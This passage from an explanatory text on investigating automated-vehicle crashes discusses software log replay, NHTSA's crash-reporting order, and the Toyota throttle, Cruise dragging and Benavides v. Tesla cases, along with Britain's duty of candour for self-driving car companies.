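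| Identify the version | Read the version number, if the car stores it | A list of what changed between versions |
| Reconstruct | Measure the scene and collect video from other vehicles | The meaning of each entry in the log |
| Replay | Drive a similar car at a dummy vehicle | The same software, and a computer set up to run it |
| Decide where the fault lies | Question the driver, and read the manual and the law | Design documents and test results that record what its engineers knew |

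Suppose the log shows that the car was doing 30 metres per second when the software first reported the fire engine, 50 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 9 m/s², which is about the most that good tyres allow on a dry road. If the software also first reports the fire engine at 50 metres in the replay, the investigators have reproduced the failure and can change one thing at a time. They might stop the software from discarding radar echoes from stationary objects. If it then reports the fire engine at 140 metres, where a deceleration of 3.2 m/s² would have been enough, they have a good explanation. But if the unaltered software reports it at 140 metres in the replay, the cause may be something the recording does not contain, such as an overloaded computer that processed the images late.

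A replay becomes less reliable once the altered software brakes. The recorded images come from a car that kept going, so a simulator has to generate what the cameras would have seen from then on.

The same log can also support more than one conclusion about what was at fault. If engineers meant to keep echoes from vehicles in the lane but a programming error deleted them, the code is at fault. If they discarded the echoes on purpose to avoid false alarms, the design is at fault. The driver may also be at fault, for example for looking at a phone. In the Tempe crash, the investigators found fault with the operator, the company and the state.

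The NTSB depends on manufacturers, so it makes them parties to its investigations. Their engineers help interpret the data, but the board writes the conclusions. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published its own account of the data.

UN Regulation 157 makes crashes involving Level 3 cars easier to investigate by requiring the cars to record when the system switched on or off, when it asked the user to take over, and which software version was present. These records can show whether the user or the system was driving, but they can't explain why the software missed a fire engine, because the recorder does not need to store camera images. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* reports that experts also proposed changes to the data-storage rules in the draft of Regulation 185.

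### What American companies have to report

American officials learn of many crashes through an order that requires over a hundred named companies to report them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes it as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

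| Result of the crash | Level 2 assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
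| Less property damage | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or hit something |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash, even if only from an unconfirmed allegation. Under the 30-second rule, a company cannot leave out a crash just because the system handed control back shortly before the impact. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

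If a Level 2 car hits a fire engine but no airbag goes off and nobody needs hospital treatment, its maker does not have to report the crash, even if the car is towed away. The same crash would have to be reported if the car were a driverless taxi.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will file about 9,100 initial crash reports a year and spend two hours on each. The agency calls the reporting order an early warning. It uses the reports to choose which crashes to investigate, and can demand more data during an investigation.

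The reports cannot show which company's cars are safest, because the companies don't have to say how far their cars drive. If one company's cars crash 40 times in 100 million miles and another's crash 10 times in 5 million, the second company reports a quarter as many crashes but has five times the crash rate.

Level 2 crashes are also underreported, and more so for some manufacturers than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that most of these cars are privately owned, so a manufacturer whose cars don't transmit data may never learn of a crash. A manufacturer whose cars report an airbag deployment within minutes will learn of many more crashes, which will make its safety record look worse. First reports may be incomplete, and the order does not require companies to seek further details. The reports do not include near misses.

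A company may ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA still sees them, but outside researchers don't get the information most useful for explaining a crash.

Some people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused. It argued that verification would delay the reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares them with police reports, news coverage and complaints. Speed is a good reason not to verify every first report, but NHTSA then needs staff who can recognise when a report leaves something out. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a regulation.

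### Toyota's throttle

NHTSA had to investigate safety-critical software long before driverless taxis existed. In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty police officer and three members of his family. A floor mat meant for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals, but many people suspected the electronics. In these cars, sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer, rather than a cable from the pedal, opened the throttle to control the engine's power.

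NHTSA had looked into complaints about Toyota's throttles several times, but it lacked the specialists to rule out a software fault convincingly. In March 2010, after hearings in Congress, it asked NASA for help because NASA's engineers had experience with software that must not fail.

The NASA team spent about ten months on the throttle system, concentrating on the Toyota Camry. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of code with programs that search for errors, modelled the software's logic, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and took pedals apart. In some pedals they found tin whiskers, hair-thin growths of metal that can cause short circuits. They did not find an electronic fault that would open the throttle wide, as the complaints described, without being detected by the system's own checks.

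In the report that NHTSA released in February 2011, the NASA engineers also cautioned that failing to find such a fault did not prove that none could occur. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful and announced that electronics had not caused the high-speed incidents. NHTSA had separate evidence for blaming drivers in many cases. It had read the event data recorders of 58 crashed Toyotas, and more than half had recorded no braking, as expected if drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

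The software question came back in an Oklahoma courtroom in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit in 2007 and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied the code for the plaintiffs under tight security, told the jury how the throttle could stick:

1. A single changed bit in the computer's memory stops one of the tasks that the processor runs.
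2. That task sets the throttle, and it also performs several of the checks meant to catch a throttle fault.
3. A timer called a watchdog should restart the computer when software stops working, but it fails to notice that this task has died.
4. The throttle stays where it was, which may be open.

Barr also testified that Toyota had told NASA the computer's main memory could detect and correct changed bits, but that the 2005 Camry's memory could not. If he was right, the NASA engineers had relied on a false statement and so paid too little attention to failures caused by such changes. Philip Koopman, who later helped find the gap in the safe-distance formula, testified that Toyota's development practices were inadequate.

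Toyota disputed these claims, and nobody could show that the task had died in Bookout's car, since the failure would leave no trace. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict does not overturn NASA's finding, because a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, but it does make it hard to treat that finding as final.

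A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had already considered what NHTSA should learn from the affair. In *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), the committee accepted the agency's reasons for closing its earlier investigations but was troubled that the agency could not convincingly answer the public's questions about electronics. It thought NHTSA could not realistically employ experts in every relevant technology, so it recommended a standing advisory committee with members from fields such as software, electronics and human factors. It also recommended a review of what the defect investigators needed.

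That advice is sensible, as long as someone at the agency knows enough to ask the advisers the right questions. Toyota's engineers should have established whether one fault could disable both the throttle control and the checks on it. NHTSA didn't need to know this in advance, but it needed people who would check a statement about the computer's memory against the hardware.

Toyota had meanwhile begun fitting software that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and the accelerator together. This helps protect drivers from trapped pedals and many electronic faults, even if no one has determined which caused a given crash. It may not help if the fault that causes the acceleration also stops the override from running.

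### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

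Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's. Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The engineers had programmed the car to move out of traffic after such an impact. A camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not detect that she was under the car. When a wheel slipped against her, the software treated the odd wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and finally stopped the car.

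Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule, but it is safe only if the car can detect anyone beneath it, and apparently nobody had made sure that it could. The engineers who wrote the collision response needed to know how often the perception system loses track of a person who has fallen. Exponent pointed out that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

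By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. Staff met city, state and federal officials that day. They planned to let the officials see the dragging in a video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody said that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and a later one.

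| Authority | What it did |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million, and closer reporting |
| US Department of Justice | Fine of $500,000, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

General Motors lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, or more than $7 million a day, so the payments together equaled about seven hours of losses. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars to change how the cars respond after a collision, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

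The officials in those meetings needed to know that the car had dragged her, which any of a hundred people could have told them and which took no understanding of perception software. But an official who knew more about such systems might have asked what the car did after it stopped, since the software makes a separate decision to move to a safe place. Cruise had one day to make its first report. NHTSA has since abolished that deadline, and a company in the same position now has five days.

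### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had been standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

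In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. McGee, who had settled separately, bore the other 67 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee would have answered most questions about his role correctly, although he had never read the manual. Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, stressing McGee's admissions that he had to control the car and watch the road while Autopilot was on, and that he knew it would not stop at a stop sign. In the last 75 seconds before the crash, the car gave him one audible warning and four visual ones, including one that the cruise control would not brake because he was pressing the accelerator.

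But McGee also told the jury that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake. A driver can believe this and still know who is responsible, and the belief makes reaching for a phone seem less dangerous. The drivers who hit the inflatable car on the test track had made a similar mistake.

It took years to recover the full crash data. The plaintiffs wanted a package of data that the car had assembled about the collision. Tesla had a copy. But according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the company concluded that the car had never sent the package, and said it had no access to the car's computers because it understood that the Florida Highway Patrol had them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's driving computer, along with signs that Tesla had received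 a copy shortly after the crash.

The plaintiffs called this a cover-up. Tesla points out that the judge rejected the accusation of bad faith and found that the plaintiffs' case had not been harmed, because their experts eventually got the data. Even on Tesla's account, outsiders needed unusual skill to discover what the company had on its servers. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises Tesla owners to have the insurer hold a wrecked car until they know what happened.

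The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a better way to monitor drivers than sensing their hands on the wheel, designed the emergency braking to respond to obstacles outside the lane, and given better warnings. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all those features, that none could have avoided the crash at that speed, and that McGee alone had caused it.

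This answer is strong on emergency braking but weaker on the choice of roads. Keeping Autopilot off roads with junctions doesn't require better brakes, and Cadillac's Super Cruise already restricted itself to mapped motorways and monitored the driver's face. Nobody can know whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had been steering the car himself. The jury did not have to identify which of the plaintiffs' theories it accepted, so an engineer can't work out from the 33 percent what to change.

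Tesla had earlier tried to keep the case from reaching a jury, but the judge let the main claims proceed. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the victims were bystanders. They had accepted no terms and could not have read any warning on the dashboard.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). By contrast, a Florida state court in 2025 refused to allow punitive damages in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Tesla has appealed the verdict Bloom upheld. The plaintiffs maintain that the jury heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that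 defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla again urged the appeal court to throw out the verdict, blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

McGee should have known that pressing the accelerator left him without the car's braking. But Tesla was better placed to know how often drivers misjudge when the car will back them up, and it admitted that it had known of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver had the steering assistance on. Tesla made two changes before the verdict. It began monitoring drivers with a cabin camera in 2021, and in December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, it recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls against misuse.

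### Making companies tell what they know

Regulators who cannot read the code can still require people who can read it to disclose what they have found. This **duty of candour** partly replaces expertise, because regulators no longer have to find every problem themselves.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 backs the duty with criminal offences. The company that answers for an authorised self-driving car, or a licensed operator of cars that have no user-in-charge, commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it has to provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence, when somebody dies or is seriously injured in circumstances connected with the false or missing information. Individual managers can also be prosecuted, which matters because a large company can treat a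 fine like Cruise's as a minor expense. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. The full scheme is not yet in operation, so its effect on what companies disclose is unknown.

A law like this would work best in a case like Cruise's, where many employees knew the crucial fact and any official would have understood it. It could also have made Toyota more careful about what it told NASA. A company can honestly deny having a file that nobody has looked for properly, so in the Tesla case a duty to disclose would have needed to come with a duty to search.

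A company cannot disclose a weakness it has not found, such as a type of lorry that a trained network fails to recognise, even under threat of prison. Even if a company discloses everything, the regulator may not understand what it means. If Toyota had correctly told NHTSA in 2010 that the Camry's memory could not correct a changed bit, someone at the agency would still have had to realise that this could leave the throttle open.
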